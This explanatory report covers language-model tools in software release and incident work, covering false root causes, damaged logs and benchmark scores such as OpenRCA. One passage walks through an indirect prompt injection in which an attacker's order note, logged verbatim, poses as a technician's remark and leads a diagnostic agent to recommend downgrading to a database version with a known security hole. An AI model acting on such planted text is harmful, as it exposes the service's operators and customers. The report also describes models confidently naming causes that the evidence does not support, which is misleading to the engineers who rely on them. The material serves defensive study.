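# Risks of generative AI in software release and incident work: false root causes, corrupted logs and injected data

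## Where language models enter release and incident work

Teams that run online services regularly do release work, which puts software changes into use, and incident work, which involves detecting failures, finding their causes and restoring service. Both require a lot of reading, often in a hurry, and software teams now use language models for some of it. These are the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in and produce text. The models summarise proposed changes, sort alerts, read logs and name the likely cause of an outage. A few can also change the running system. Engineers call this AIOps (AI for IT operations), a term that also covers older statistical methods.

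*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) covers 145 papers on language models and logs from 2020 to 2025, very few of them from before 2023. About two-thirds of the work concerns detecting anomalies or turning raw log lines into structured data. Newer papers more often ask the model to explain a failure. These explanations are more useful to engineers but much harder to check.

Failures are hard to explain partly because of how services are structured. A web shop, for example, usually consists of many small programs that each do one job and call the others over a network, and a fault in one often shows up as a failure in another. A *multi-hop fault* is one whose visible symptoms appear in a different component, one or more dependencies away.

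### One change to a web shop

In an invented shop, a checkout service calls a payment service, which in turn calls a card company. The shop's problems follow a short example in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026).

A developer notices that the payment service repeatedly fetches the same customer records, so she writes a change that keeps them in memory, with no limit on how many. Her proposed change, the *diff*, goes to a colleague for review, and a language model may summarise it or give it a risk score. It then enters the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, the automated steps that build and test the program. Along the way it must pass a *release gate*, a rule that blocks or delays a change, or requires more review, when a condition such as a failed test or a high risk score is met.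 According to JetBrains' *AI in DevOps* (2026), models in the pipeline mostly help to produce and interpret evidence for the release decision. They read the logs of failed builds and suggest causes, draft fixes for security holes, and pick the tests most relevant to a diff. Her change passes every test because none runs long enough for the memory to fill.

The team first releases the new version to a small share of customers (a *canary* release) and compares it with the old one. The two look alike for an hour, so the team releases the new version to everyone. A model that advised shipping at this point would have drawn a fair conclusion from accurate data that covered too short a period.

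During all this, the team watches *telemetry*, the records that a running system produces about itself. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, divide it into logs (text records of single events), metrics (measurements over time, such as memory use) and traces (the path of one request through several services). By the afternoon, the metrics for the payment service look bad because it keeps stalling to free up memory. Checkout's calls to it time out, and checkout's retries add to the load. Eventually checkout becomes slower than the team's limit allows, and a monitoring rule raises an alert about checkout rather than the payment service. Language models do little of this detection. Zhao and colleagues judge that direct detection by a model brings mixed gains at high cost, and that having the model write rules for a cheaper detector is more practical.

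Other alerts follow, for payment stalls, abandoned baskets and a growing queue of orders. *Triage* means sorting alerts or log entries by urgency and deciding who, if anyone, should look at them. A model can help group related alerts and choose the team. COLA, one of the systems in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, uses ordinary correlation for the easy pairs of alerts and a language model only for the ambiguous ones. Mistakes in triage carry into the investigation. If the payment alert is put in a separate ticket, the engineer investigating checkout may never see it.

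The next step is *root cause analysis* (RCA), working back from the symptoms of a failure to the fault that started it. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause more narrowly, as the first link in the chain of causes under investigation that an operator could have done something about. By that definition, the cause is the release with its unlimited store of records. The diagnosis "The payment service ran out of memory" identifies the right service but omits the release, which someone could undo.

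Undoing a release means a *rollback*, a return to the previous version. This is one form of *remediation*, the action taken to repair a failure; others include a restart or a configuration change. The choice depends on the diagnosis, and a poor choice can seem to work for a while. For example, restarting the payment service empties its memory, and checkout speeds up. An engineer who had wrongly blamed a burst of traffic would seem to be right until the memory filled again. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diviner* that if a rollback fails to restore the service, that weakens the claim that the release was the only thing wrong.

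Afterwards the team writes a review of the incident, which a model may draft. The review can also become input for later diagnoses. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of research in which models predict causes from written incident reports instead of telemetry, because the reports contain things that telemetry often lacks, such as the effect on customers and the engineers' reasoning. Zhao and colleagues warn that if such records are kept without being checked, a tool can retrieve an incorrect diagnosis as support for the next one. A false cause in the shop's review could therefore mislead a diagnosis months after the outage.

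### The agent's cycle

Early tools received a prepared bundle of data and returned one answer. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly chooses and calls tools, such as log queries or shell commands, until it gives an answer. Pasquini and colleagues divide its work into three stages. In *activation*, an alert, a ticket or a chat message starts the agent. During *analysis*, it queries telemetry and the system over several rounds. In *solution submission*, it sends a report to a person or to another agent that carries out the repair.

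Most of the work is analysis. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a case much like the shop's, in which a service slows down after a routine deployment. The agent first retrieves the recent changes and finds out who owns the service. It then runs a few queries to distinguish between the possible causes, and proposes a remedy. In the shop, a trace would show checkout waiting on payment, the memory metric would show use climbing from the release onward, and the deployment record would show which version to return to. Ghosh and colleagues report that at Meta, an agent called Diviner took a median of 7 minutes to reach a first useful hypothesis and about 15 to reach a conclusion.

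Zhao and colleagues write the choice that the agent makes at each step as

d ~ π(B, O, G, K, T, P)

Here d is the decision, which can be a query, a test, an action, a call for human help, or a stop. π is the agent's way of choosing, and the letters in brackets are its inputs. B is its current view of the candidate causes, O everything it has observed so far, G the map of which component depends on which, K stored knowledge such as repair instructions and past incidents, T the available tools, and P its permissions. The true state of the system is not an input, so the agent has to rely on what it has observed. Those observations also shape its next queries, so an early misreading can determine what it reads later.

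### Who carries out the answer

Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two modes of use. In human-in-the-loop mode, the agent analyses the problem and recommends a remedy, which a person, typically the engineer on call, carries out. In fully autonomous mode, the agent handles the whole task. The person in the first mode is a safeguard only to the extent that she checks the advice. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, can leave her adding delay but little protection.

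There are steps between the two. Zhao and colleagues grade tools by the most they do without a new human decision. They applied this scale to 22 published language-model systems.

| Level | What the tool does | In the web shop | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Retrieves, summarises, recommends | Suggests from the data supplied that the payment release is at fault | 14 |
| Read-only investigator | Also chooses and runs its own queries | Searches traces and release records until it has a cause | 6 |
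| Supervised operator | Carries out an action that a person has approved | Rolls back once the engineer agrees | 0 |
| Bounded closed loop | Carries out reversible actions from a set that people approved in advance | Rolls back unprompted | 2 |

These counts cover systems in the research literature, graded by what their evaluations tested, and don't measure how many companies run each kind. Of the two systems at the top level, one was evaluated in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and the other was tested only in simulated environments. Bilal and colleagues reach a similar view from a separate body of literature. They find the evidence comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete as tools get closer to making changes.

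### How widely teams use them

Meta gives one of the fuller accounts from a company using language models in incident work. Its Diviner system has supported several thousand incidents, several hundred of them high severity. Alerts now trigger several thousand Diviner investigations a month, but people still decide on mitigation. Ghosh and colleagues, who work at Meta, report that Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases. Incidents with Diviner's help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, though this comparison is observational, and some of the gap may reflect which incidents got the help.

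Surveys suggest that most software teams are far behind Meta. JetBrains found that more than 90% of developers use AI at work, but 73% of organisations in an October 2025 survey used none in their CI/CD pipelines. In a January 2026 survey, 78.2% of respondents used none there. The first figure counts organisations and the second counts people, so the difference is not evidence that use declined. The most common reason for not using AI in pipelines was that respondents saw no clear use or value (60%), while 36% cited a lack of trust in the results. JetBrains sells a CI/CD product, and its article gives no sample sizes. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) found that 76% of developers did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring.

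These numbers may already be too low. Stack Overflow (2026) found that daily use of AI agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, though that covers work of every kind. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 practitioners in which 91% thought help with root causes would be at least somewhat valuable. For a tool that acts by itself, the figure was 77%, and 15% were sceptical, compared with 4 to 5% for the other uses. Grafana Labs sells monitoring software, and the question was about what people want. None of these figures measures how many teams let a model diagnose live outages.

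### Three sources of error

Suppose that the agent gets the shop's outage wrong and the faulty release stays in place. It can have arrived there by three routes.

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from complete and accurate telemetry. For example, checkout may have logged thousands of timeouts while the payment service's memory has only crept upwards, and the agent blames checkout's retry setting. Zhao and colleagues note that retries and queues can make a component affected by a fault look more abnormal than the one that started it. The retry setting is then a *false root cause*, one that the tool states but that did not start the failure. If the agent adds that someone changed the setting that morning, and no record it read mentions such a change, the cause is also *hallucinated*, because the evidence does not support it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) studies reasoning errors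 like these by examining how models reason about root causes in isolation.

*Corrupted input* is telemetry that is missing, truncated, garbled, duplicated or out of order because of an accident or processing, with no attacker involved. Suppose the program that collects the payment service's logs runs out of memory and crashes at two o'clock. The agent searches for payment errors after two, finds none, and rules the payment service out. Ghosh and colleagues list a similar mistake, treating a failed query as evidence that a symptom is absent, among the reasons general-purpose agents do badly at root cause analysis.

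The third case is *injected data*, text that an outsider causes a system to record so that a model will later read it and be misled. For example, an attacker places orders with a malformed delivery note, and checkout logs an error that includes the note word for word. The attacker has written the note to read like a technician's remark that the database version is to blame and an older version will fix the problem. The agent then recommends downgrading to that older version, which has a known security hole. This is *indirect prompt injection*, an attack that reaches a model through data it reads rather than through what its user types. Pasquini and colleagues have built similar attacks.

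The engineer on call receives much the same fluent paragraph, with a cause and a recommendation, whether the model misread sound data, worked from damaged logs or was misled by injected text, and she may be unable to tell which of these happened from the paragraph alone. A test for one kind of error can miss the others entirely. To measure errors on sound data, evaluators replay past incidents with complete records and a known cause, and count the correct answers. A tool that does well on that test could still fail as soon as a log goes missing, so evaluators also delete or scramble records and watch whether the tool changes its answer or admits that it cannot decide. Random damage will almost never produce a persuasive false explanation, so testing for injected data requires someone to write such explanations and get them into the logs from outside.

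These problems also need different remedies. A better model, or a better procedure for weighing rival explanations, should help with the first kind of error. It can do only so much about missing logs because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, reasoning cannot recover what nobody recorded. The remedy there is to collect the data properly and mark the gaps. Complete, accurate logging does not protect against the planted delivery note, because it preserves the note exactly. Defences against injection start by treating telemetry as untrusted, for instance by stripping out text that customers can write. That could remove evidence of the real cause if a customer's odd but innocent delivery note had crashed the checkout.

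## Preparing the logs: missing, truncated and corrupted data

Before a language model reads a log line, one program writes it and another collects it. Others may sample the lines, match them to patterns and drop duplicates. A search then has to find the line, and it has to fit into the model's input. Most of these steps exist to save money or space, and each can lose or distort data. The example is again the invented web shop, where the payment service fills its memory with customer records.

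### Collection and sampling

A log line exists only if a developer wrote an instruction to record it. *ARMOR* (Qian, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that older services and components from outside suppliers often lack such instructions.

A collector, a small program that runs alongside the service, then forwards the line to central storage. Collectors run out of memory and crash, networks drop data, buffers fill up, and storage systems limit how much they accept. A single crash can wipe out a whole stream of data while the service carries on normally. Qian and colleagues explain that heavy traffic often precedes a failure, and that operations teams routinely cut back telemetry during heavy traffic to save bandwidth for customers. Gaps therefore tend to fall in the periods that someone later has to investigate.

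Many diagnostic tools need a value for every minute, so they fill gaps with zeros. For memory or processor use, a row of zeros looks like a healthy, idle service. Qian and colleagues withheld data from ART, an existing diagnostic system that doesn't use a language model. ART still worked moderately well without logs, but it became much worse at locating the faulty component without metrics. Their own system receives a marker for each type of data, 1 if it arrived and 0 if it did not, so it can distinguish a gap from a true zero. They did not test language models, but a model given a table of zeros without such a marker has no better way to tell the difference.

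Traces take up a lot of space, so teams often keep only a sample. Suppose the shop traces 1% of requests, choosing each independently, and a fault hits 40 requests. Each of these has a 99% chance of going untraced, so the chance that no trace records the fault is

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. The fault would have to hit about 300 requests before the shop had a 95% chance of tracing at least one. With 40, an agent that searches the traces will find only healthy requests two times out of three, and it may conclude that the service was fine. Some tracing systems wait until a request has finished and then keep the slow or failed ones. This helps a lot with timeouts, but not with a fault that quickly returns a wrong price.

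### Templates and duplicates

The stored logs are usually still too long for a model. Programs repeatedly write the same few sentences with different values, so a parser can split each line into a fixed *template* and its variable parts. Drain, a common parser, sorts lines through a shallow tree by the words at each position, then compares them with its existing templates. In an example from *LLMLogAnalyzer* (Cai, Ryan and Karie, 2025), Drain turns several start-up messages into one template, "startup succeeded", and puts the name of each program in a separate column.

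Parsers can mistakenly merge two different messages or split one message into several, and Ma and colleagues note that the boundary between fixed text and values is often ambiguous. Even with a perfect parser, the tool loses information if it passes on the template without the values.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Evelien Riddell and colleagues use Drain and then thin out the result. They keep lines logged as errors and lines with rare templates. For a frequent template, they keep one line per component, the first occurrence. This makes the logs fit into the model's input, and it suits faults that announce themselves with an error or an unusual message. It works badly for the shop. Suppose the payment service writes one status line a minute:

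```
09:00:00 INFO   payment   store holds 1,200 records, memory 11%
09:01:00 INFO   payment   store holds 1,465 records, memory 11%
         (357 similar lines)
14:59:00 INFO   payment   store holds 96,335 records, memory 97%
15:00:12 ERROR  checkout  call to payment timed out after 3000 ms
```

The 360 status lines share one template, so the model receives this:

```
09:00:00 INFO   payment   store holds 1,200 records, memory 11%
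15:00:12 ERROR  checkout  call to payment timed out after 3000 ms
```

Both lines are accurate, but together they suggest that payment had plenty of memory and that engineers should look for the cause in checkout. Nothing in the model's input shows that the status line ever changed. A slightly longer summary, with the count and the first, last, lowest and highest value for each template, would have preserved the rise from 11% to 97%.

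The memory metric might still lead to the right diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues turn a metric into an alert when it rises more than three standard deviations above its mean over a period. A sudden jump after a quiet spell will usually trigger this rule, but a steady climb may not. If the period covers only the climb, the values are spread evenly from the lowest to the highest. The standard deviation is then the range divided by √12, and the highest value is half the range above the mean, which is √3, or about 1.7, standard deviations. The climb therefore never triggers an alert, but it would if the mean and standard deviation came from the quiet day before.

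Preparation can also add misleading signals. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examines Bank, a dataset from the public OpenRCA collection, which contains ten days of telemetry and 136 deliberately introduced faults. Existing methods flagged the routine memory-cleaning logs of four servers as anomalous in 82–87% of fault-free periods. When these logs appeared during an incident, the server that wrote them was the root cause only 8–15% of the time. The faulty component was among the flagged candidates in 99% of incidents but had the highest anomaly score in only 8%, so a model that relies on the scores will usually investigate the wrong component first. The paper proposes stating in the prompt how often each signal looks abnormal when there is no fault.

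### Retrieval and the input limit

A tool then has to choose which prepared data to show the model. Cai and colleagues cut the raw log into chunks of about 1,024 tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). For questions that need only part of the log, their tool searches by keyword, type of event or similarity of meaning. The similarity search returns the two chunks closest to the question. In a log of a million tokens, that is about 0.2% of the log, or 2 of about 977 chunks.

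This is a particular problem for multi-hop faults. A search based on a question about slow checkout will tend to return passages about slow checkout and miss the lines about the payment service's memory, which share almost no words with the question. A chunk boundary can also separate an error from the line that explains it.

Agents that write their own queries avoid the fixed limit of two chunks, but they can stop too early. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the agent supplied with OpenRCA often failed to examine all the available files and tended to pick the first anomaly it found. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of agents on cloud failures, describes two other mistakes. Agents sometimes ignored the absence of logs from a failed component, although a sudden stop in logging is a clue. They can also mislead themselves, for example by testing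 a connection on the wrong port and treating the real failure that results as a symptom of the outage.

If the payment service's status lines stop at two o'clock, the service or its log collector may have failed, or the agent may have searched for the wrong name. The agent cannot tell which from the payment logs alone. It also needs a record of whether the collector was working, which many tools do not supply.

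The search results still have to fit within the model's input limit. Riddell and colleagues chose models that accept at least 128,000 tokens, but raw telemetry can easily exceed that. Cutting off the start of the shop's log removes the release and the early growth, while cutting off the end removes the timeouts. In one test in *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) cut text from the middle of long requests, leaving 3,000 characters of each. Cutting the middle of the shop's log could leave the nine o'clock status line and the three o'clock timeout, much as removing duplicates did. A note such as "357 lines omitted" takes up almost no space, and with it the model at least has evidence that the log is incomplete.

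### Experiments with damaged logs

Researchers first damaged logs on purpose to test how anomaly detectors handle software changes. When a new version rewords or reorders its log messages, a detector trained on the old version may fail. *OneLog* (2021) imitated such changes by duplicating, removing and shuffling log events. Its detector classified stretches of log as normal or anomalous. The F1 score reflects both missed anomalies and false alarms, and the best possible score is 100. At a noise ratio of 0.3, the score fell from 99.99 to 94.11 on logs from a distributed file system and from 97.44 to 94.83 on logs from Hadoop, a data-processing system. It did not fall on logs from a supercomputer.

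Later work used language models. *LLM meets ML* (2024) altered event sequences and template wording. On one of its two datasets, its detector, FlexLog, beat the alternatives at every level of sequence changes. In *LLM-based event log analysis techniques*, Akhtar, Khan and Parkinson (2025) describe a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on logs that performed well as long as no more than 30% of the logs in its input had changed.

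These results are reassuring only about detection. A detector can still flag a log as abnormal when a third of its lines are missing, but a diagnosis may depend on a single line that was lost.

The type of damage also matters. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) tested Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023 that they had trained further on logs. They tried structural changes, changes in meaning and wrong labels, each at noise levels of 5%, 15% and 25%. F1 scores stayed high throughout, and structural changes did the least harm. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) found a similar pattern in security work. Randomly inserting or deleting characters in 10% of the input reduced performance by less than 5%, while paraphrasing reduced it much more.

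A likely explanation is that a reworded sentence is harder to spot than a garbled word because it still looks sound. If so, teams should be careful about having one model summarise logs for another, since a summary is a rewording. Neither study tested this.

Li and colleagues also show how a robustness score can mislead. Their score starts at 100 and drops with any change in F1 between clean and noisy logs. A model they prompted to reason step by step, without further training, scored 100 because noise didn't change its F1, but its average F1 on clean logs was only about 61.

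Two experiments from 2026 use current models, and both remove records rather than corrupt them. The first, *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, simulated break-ins to investigate. Each incident came in up to seven versions, such as full logs, logs from individual machines without the network logs, logs kept for a shorter period, and sampled logs. The researchers decided in advance which combinations of records would prove each of the attacker's actions, and they counted an action as covered if the model's report cited one of those combinations.

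Among actions provable both with and without the network logs, coverage fell only from 27.5% to 25.9% when those logs were missing. The net drop was small because newly documented actions nearly offset the losses, which amounted to 35.5% of the actions that the models had documented from the full logs. In about 73% of these losses, the agent never retrieved the necessary records. In the rest, it retrieved them but did not cite them. One agent had a list of the available sources but kept querying a missing web-access log, and it never found the surviving records of how the attacker's file had appeared. The comparison uses one run per case, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

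Zhu and Pu removed individual fields instead of whole sources. Their 312 traces come from simulated workflows in which AI components update a record. In the faulty workflows, a component picks the wrong record, a later component acts on that choice several steps afterwards, and a final check fails. This artificial setup resembles a multi-hop fault in a web service. With the full trace, five models identified the exact step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases.

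When only basic information remained, such as the type, status and order of events, the models still detected nearly every failure, but none found its origin more than 0.5% of the time. About 98% of their answers named the downstream symptom instead. The amount of missing data is a poor guide to how much the loss matters. Removing just the fields that recorded the faulty decision reduced accuracy to zero for all five models, while removing the bulky records of tool inputs and state changes left accuracy at 81% or higher, and four models did at least as well as before.

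Zhu and Pu also tested whether models admit that they cannot decide. They removed fields until two traces with different origins became identical, character for character, and told the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. When few fields remained, no model named an origin. When many remained, the results varied widely:

| Model | Named an origin without support | Same, when told to rule out alternatives first | Abstained although an answer was possible (before → after) |
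|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |

The instruction to rule out alternatives helped three of the five but also led to more unnecessary abstentions. The contrast with the sparse traces is worrying for incident work, because damaged telemetry usually still contains a lot of material and so looks complete enough to support an answer.

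None of these experiments tested a current model on diagnosing a service outage from garbled, shuffled or duplicated logs. The experiments with garbled logs used older models, an easier task, or security reports, so their results don't measure the error rate of an incident tool in 2026.

### Withholding a whole type of data

Riddell and colleagues studied a task closer to outage work, but tested only open-weight models, the largest with 104 billion parameters. They removed all alerts of one type at a time (those based on metrics, logs or traces) and compared accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

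Removing metrics typically lowered accuracy in naming the faulty component by 0.07 to 0.15. Removing logs had its largest effect on accuracy in naming the type of fault, which fell by up to 0.13, probably because the wording of log messages gives clues about the kind of error. Removing either metrics or logs lowered accuracy for a full diagnosis, with both component and type correct, by up to 0.10. This is a large drop, since no model scored above 0.36 on this measure even with all the data.

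Removing traces often improved results. Accuracy on the full diagnosis rose by at most 0.06 or 0.07 (the paper gives both figures), and the share of answers with a valid path from fault to symptom rose by up to 0.28. Riddell and colleagues observed that trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and that models followed the calls between services while ignoring other connections, such as services running on the same machine.

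This is weak evidence against collecting traces. The models received alerts that a statistical detector had extracted from the traces, so the extraction may be at fault. In the shop, a trace is also the most direct evidence that checkout was waiting on payment. Still, the result suggests that a team should check whether each type of data improves its tool's answers.

Losing a log sometimes makes no difference. *DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that repair data pipelines, withheld the build and test log and the list of recent changes in 10 cases, but left the exact failing test in the prompt. GPT-5's first answer was right 42% of the time without the withheld data and 43% with it. It consulted the incident reports in only 5.9% of runs, up from 3.5%, so these did not make up for the loss. The remaining code and data, along with the failing test, were enough to keep accuracy about the same.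 With only 10 cases, however, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

### A test on a solved incident

The effect of a gap depends heavily on the incident and the tool, so a team has good reason to measure it on its own data. The team needs a past incident with a confirmed cause, a frozen copy of the telemetry, and a list of the records that prove the cause. In the shop, those records are the payment service's memory readings and the record of the release. The team should also hide the written incident review from the tool, which might otherwise find the answer there.

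The team first runs the tool on the undamaged copy, perhaps ten times. If the tool names three different causes across those runs, later changes in its answer are only weak evidence that damaged data affected it. The team then applies each kind of damage to a separate fresh copy and repeats the runs.

| Damage | What it imitates | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all records of payment's memory | A crashed collector | Report that the memory data are missing |
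| Delete as many unrelated lines | Harmless sampling | Give the same answer |
| Replace the memory metric with zeros | A gap that software has filled | Question the zeros |
| Delete everything before noon | Truncation | Name payment, and note that the record starts late |
| Move payment's timestamps by five minutes | A wrong clock | Point out the conflict in the order of events |
| Reword the status lines | A summary by another model | Give the same answer |

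Deleting unrelated lines serves as a control. Wang and colleagues similarly remove equal numbers of background records to separate the effect of losing evidence from that of losing data in general.

Someone then checks every answer against the damaged copy and counts how often the tool changed its answer, kept it with support, kept it without support, or reported missing data. Suppose that, with the memory records removed, the tool names the payment release as the cause in five runs out of ten, names checkout's retry setting in three, and reports missing data in two. Its ordinary accuracy score would be 50%, but nothing left in the data supports the five correct answers, so only the two reports of missing data are sound. A tool that guesses correctly here can guess wrongly in the next incident and sound just as confident. Zhu and Pu likewise count a single named origin as unsupported even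 if it is correct.

Ten runs are enough to reveal a recurring failure but not to rule one out. A tool that fails in 26% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing ten without a failure. Over thirty runs, a tool with a failure rate of just under 10% has the same chance. Clean runs are evidence only for the incident and kind of damage tested.

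## Diagnosing an incident: how often the stated cause is wrong

Besides replaying past incidents, evaluators can test a diagnostic tool on faults they introduce on purpose, for example by filling a server's memory. Recent tools correctly diagnose between about a tenth and a half of the cases, depending on the test. Some of that variation comes from differences in the scoring rules.

### What counts as correct

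Suppose the agent in the web shop answers, "The payment service ran out of memory at about 14:50." The true cause was that morning's release, which let the service store customer records without limit. An evaluator who asks only for the faulty component would mark the answer correct. An evaluator who also asks for the start time would mark it wrong, because the memory began to fill at 09:00. An evaluator who asks for a cause the team can undo would also mark it wrong, because it doesn't mention the release.

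Evaluators also differ on how to score extra causes. If the agent had blamed both payment and checkout, some would give full marks because the list includes the right service. Hugging Face describes a stricter test, ITBench-AA, which counts each symptom or other extra that a model adds to the true cause as a false positive. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 47%. Long investigations gave models more chances to add something wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while Gemma 4 31B, a much cheaper open-weight model, averaged 58 turns and scored 37%.

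A tool's average score across different tasks can also overstate how well it diagnoses failures. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab, a test environment for operations agents, has separate scores for detecting a failure, locating it, diagnosing it and repairing it. FLASH, an older agent that uses GPT-4, averaged 59%. It detected every failure but diagnosed only 36% of them.

### OpenRCA

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from three systems: a telecom database (51), a bank (136) and an online market (148). It includes more than 68 GB of telemetry, or 523 million lines. Xu and colleagues describe the failures as real-world, although later papers treat the faults as deliberately introduced.

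They define a root cause as the component, the start time and the reason, such as high memory usage. For each failure, they randomly chose whether to ask for one, two or all three. The tool receives the half-hour in which the failure happened, the number of failures in that half-hour, and a list of every possible component and reason. An answer earns one point if every requested element is right and zero otherwise. Elements that the question didn't request don't affect the score.

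The best tool at publication was an agent that Xu and colleagues built from two language models. One decides what to examine next, and the other writes and runs code to search the telemetry files, so the data don't have to fit into a model's input. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 38 of the 335 cases (11.34%) and got at least one requested element right in 17.31%. Models without the agent received a sample of the telemetry. The best of them solved only 7.16% of the cases, even after engineers had narrowed 1,263 types of metric to 53 useful ones.

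The agent's score depended heavily on how much each question asked for. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Elements requested | Questions | Solved by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 149 | 25 (17%) |
| Two | 143 | 13 (9%) |
| Three | 43 | 0 |

With the same agent and failures, Xu and colleagues' headline figure would have been zero if they had always asked for all three elements, and about 17% if they had always asked for one.

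Some correct answers are also lucky guesses. Xu and colleagues calculate that a random choice from the lists would name the right reason 11% of the time and the right component 5% of the time. A random start time would be right 3% of the time. If the three elements came up equally often, guessing would solve roughly 3% of the cases over the actual mix of questions. Four of the six models that received an ordinary sample of the telemetry scored between 2.99% and 3.88%, little or no better than chance.

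An answer can also earn a point when its explanation is wrong. In one question, the agent had to name the component of the bank's system that had failed between 23:00 and 23:30 on 6 March 2021. It correctly named Tomcat01, an application server, but blamed lost network packets, when the recorded reason was network latency. The answer still counted as correct because only the component was required. An engineer who acted on it would have gone to the right server but tried to fix packet loss instead of latency.

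### Newer scores

The 11.34% result still ranked first on Microsoft's official *OpenRCA* (2025) leaderboard in September 2025, and all the leaderboard's entries dated from January of that year. Higher scores have appeared elsewhere.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports a rerun of the original agent with GPT-5.2. The agent solved 11% and 17% of the cases in the two halves of the market data, 28% in the bank data and 29% in the telecom data. Overall, it solved about 22% of the 335 cases, twice the original score. The paper also quotes results for RCAFlow, a system that turns troubleshooting documents into step-by-step workflows. With DeepSeek-V3, RCAFlow solved 34% of the market cases, 40% of the bank cases and 47% of the telecom cases, or about 39% overall.

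LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 34.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes OpenRCA among its capability tests, but LLM Stats lists the score as self-reported and has no verified results for the benchmark, so the score is unconfirmed.

| Tool | Model | Fully correct | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | The benchmark's creators |
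| Original agent | GPT-5.2 | 22% | Later rerun, averaged over all cases |
| RCAFlow without its knowledge base | DeepSeek-V3 | 12% | RCAFlow's developers, averaged |
| RCAFlow with its knowledge base | DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | RCAFlow's developers, averaged |
| Not listed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | Self-reported, unconfirmed |

With 335 cases, the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. The two RCAFlow rows are more informative because they use the same model. RCAFlow's knowledge base holds rules for handling faults in these particular systems, and without those rules most of its advantage disappears. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go* reports a similar effect. Rules taken from diagnosed failures in one half of the market data raised the score on the other half from 14% to 36%.

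The two halves share the same structure and the same kinds of fault, so the rules transferred easily from one to the other. A company that installs a diagnostic tool on an unfamiliar system has no such rules at first. The tool's early performance would probably be closer to the scores without rules, and the company could expect some improvement as it collects solved incidents of its own.

### Cases that the evidence may not settle

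A more basic objection comes from Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*. Traversal, which sells diagnostic tools, worked through the dataset and concluded that in several cases nobody could reliably work out the recorded cause from the telemetry. It gives three examples from the bank data:

- In case 0, the recorded cause is high memory usage on a database server. The server's memory was about 98% full before, during and after the fault, with no visible change.
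- In case 60, the recorded cause is a full disk on a web server called apache01. Thirteen components behaved abnormally, many of them more than apache01, which doesn't appear in the traces.
- In case 47, the recorded cause is processor load on a server called IG01. A second server, IG02, showed nearly the same pattern, and IG01 responded faster during the incident than before.

Xu and colleagues had three experienced engineers review 412 failures and remove 77, including those whose telemetry was missing or did not match the recorded cause. The engineers knew the recorded cause from the start and looked for abnormal behaviour only in that component, at the recorded time. Their check can therefore show that apache01 behaved abnormally, but it cannot rule out a dozen other components as equally plausible causes.

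Case 0 is more open to dispute. Xu and colleagues explain that when the bank's memory metrics showed nothing unusual, the engineers also checked response times and logs for signs of a memory fault. A flat memory metric therefore doesn't prove that the case is unsolvable. It is still unclear whether those indirect signs would lead someone who didn't already know the answer to that particular server.

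The effect on the scores depends on how many such cases there are. If a share *u* of the cases is undecidable, and a tool guesses right on those with probability *g*, the highest score it can expect is

1 − u + u × g

Traversal's three cases make up 0.9% of the dataset, so on their own they would barely affect a tool's score. If a fifth of all cases were undecidable and a guess had a 5% chance of being right, the highest expected score would be 81%. A tool that scored 35% would then have reached about 43% of that maximum. Traversal doesn't report how many cases are undecidable, so nobody can make this correction with any confidence.

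Cases that can't be decided from the evidence also reward guessing. A tool that reports insufficient evidence scores zero, while one that picks a name from the list sometimes gets a point. Higher scores could therefore partly reflect better guesses about which faults the dataset tends to contain.

The audit in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go* found that the labelled component had at least one abnormal metric in 69 of 70 cases from the market data, and in 65 of them one appeared within a minute of the recorded start. But the audit started from the labelled causes, so it shows that there was evidence for them, not that the evidence favoured them over other causes. A better check would be to give engineers the telemetry without the recorded cause and see how often they agree on it. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Traversal reports such a test.

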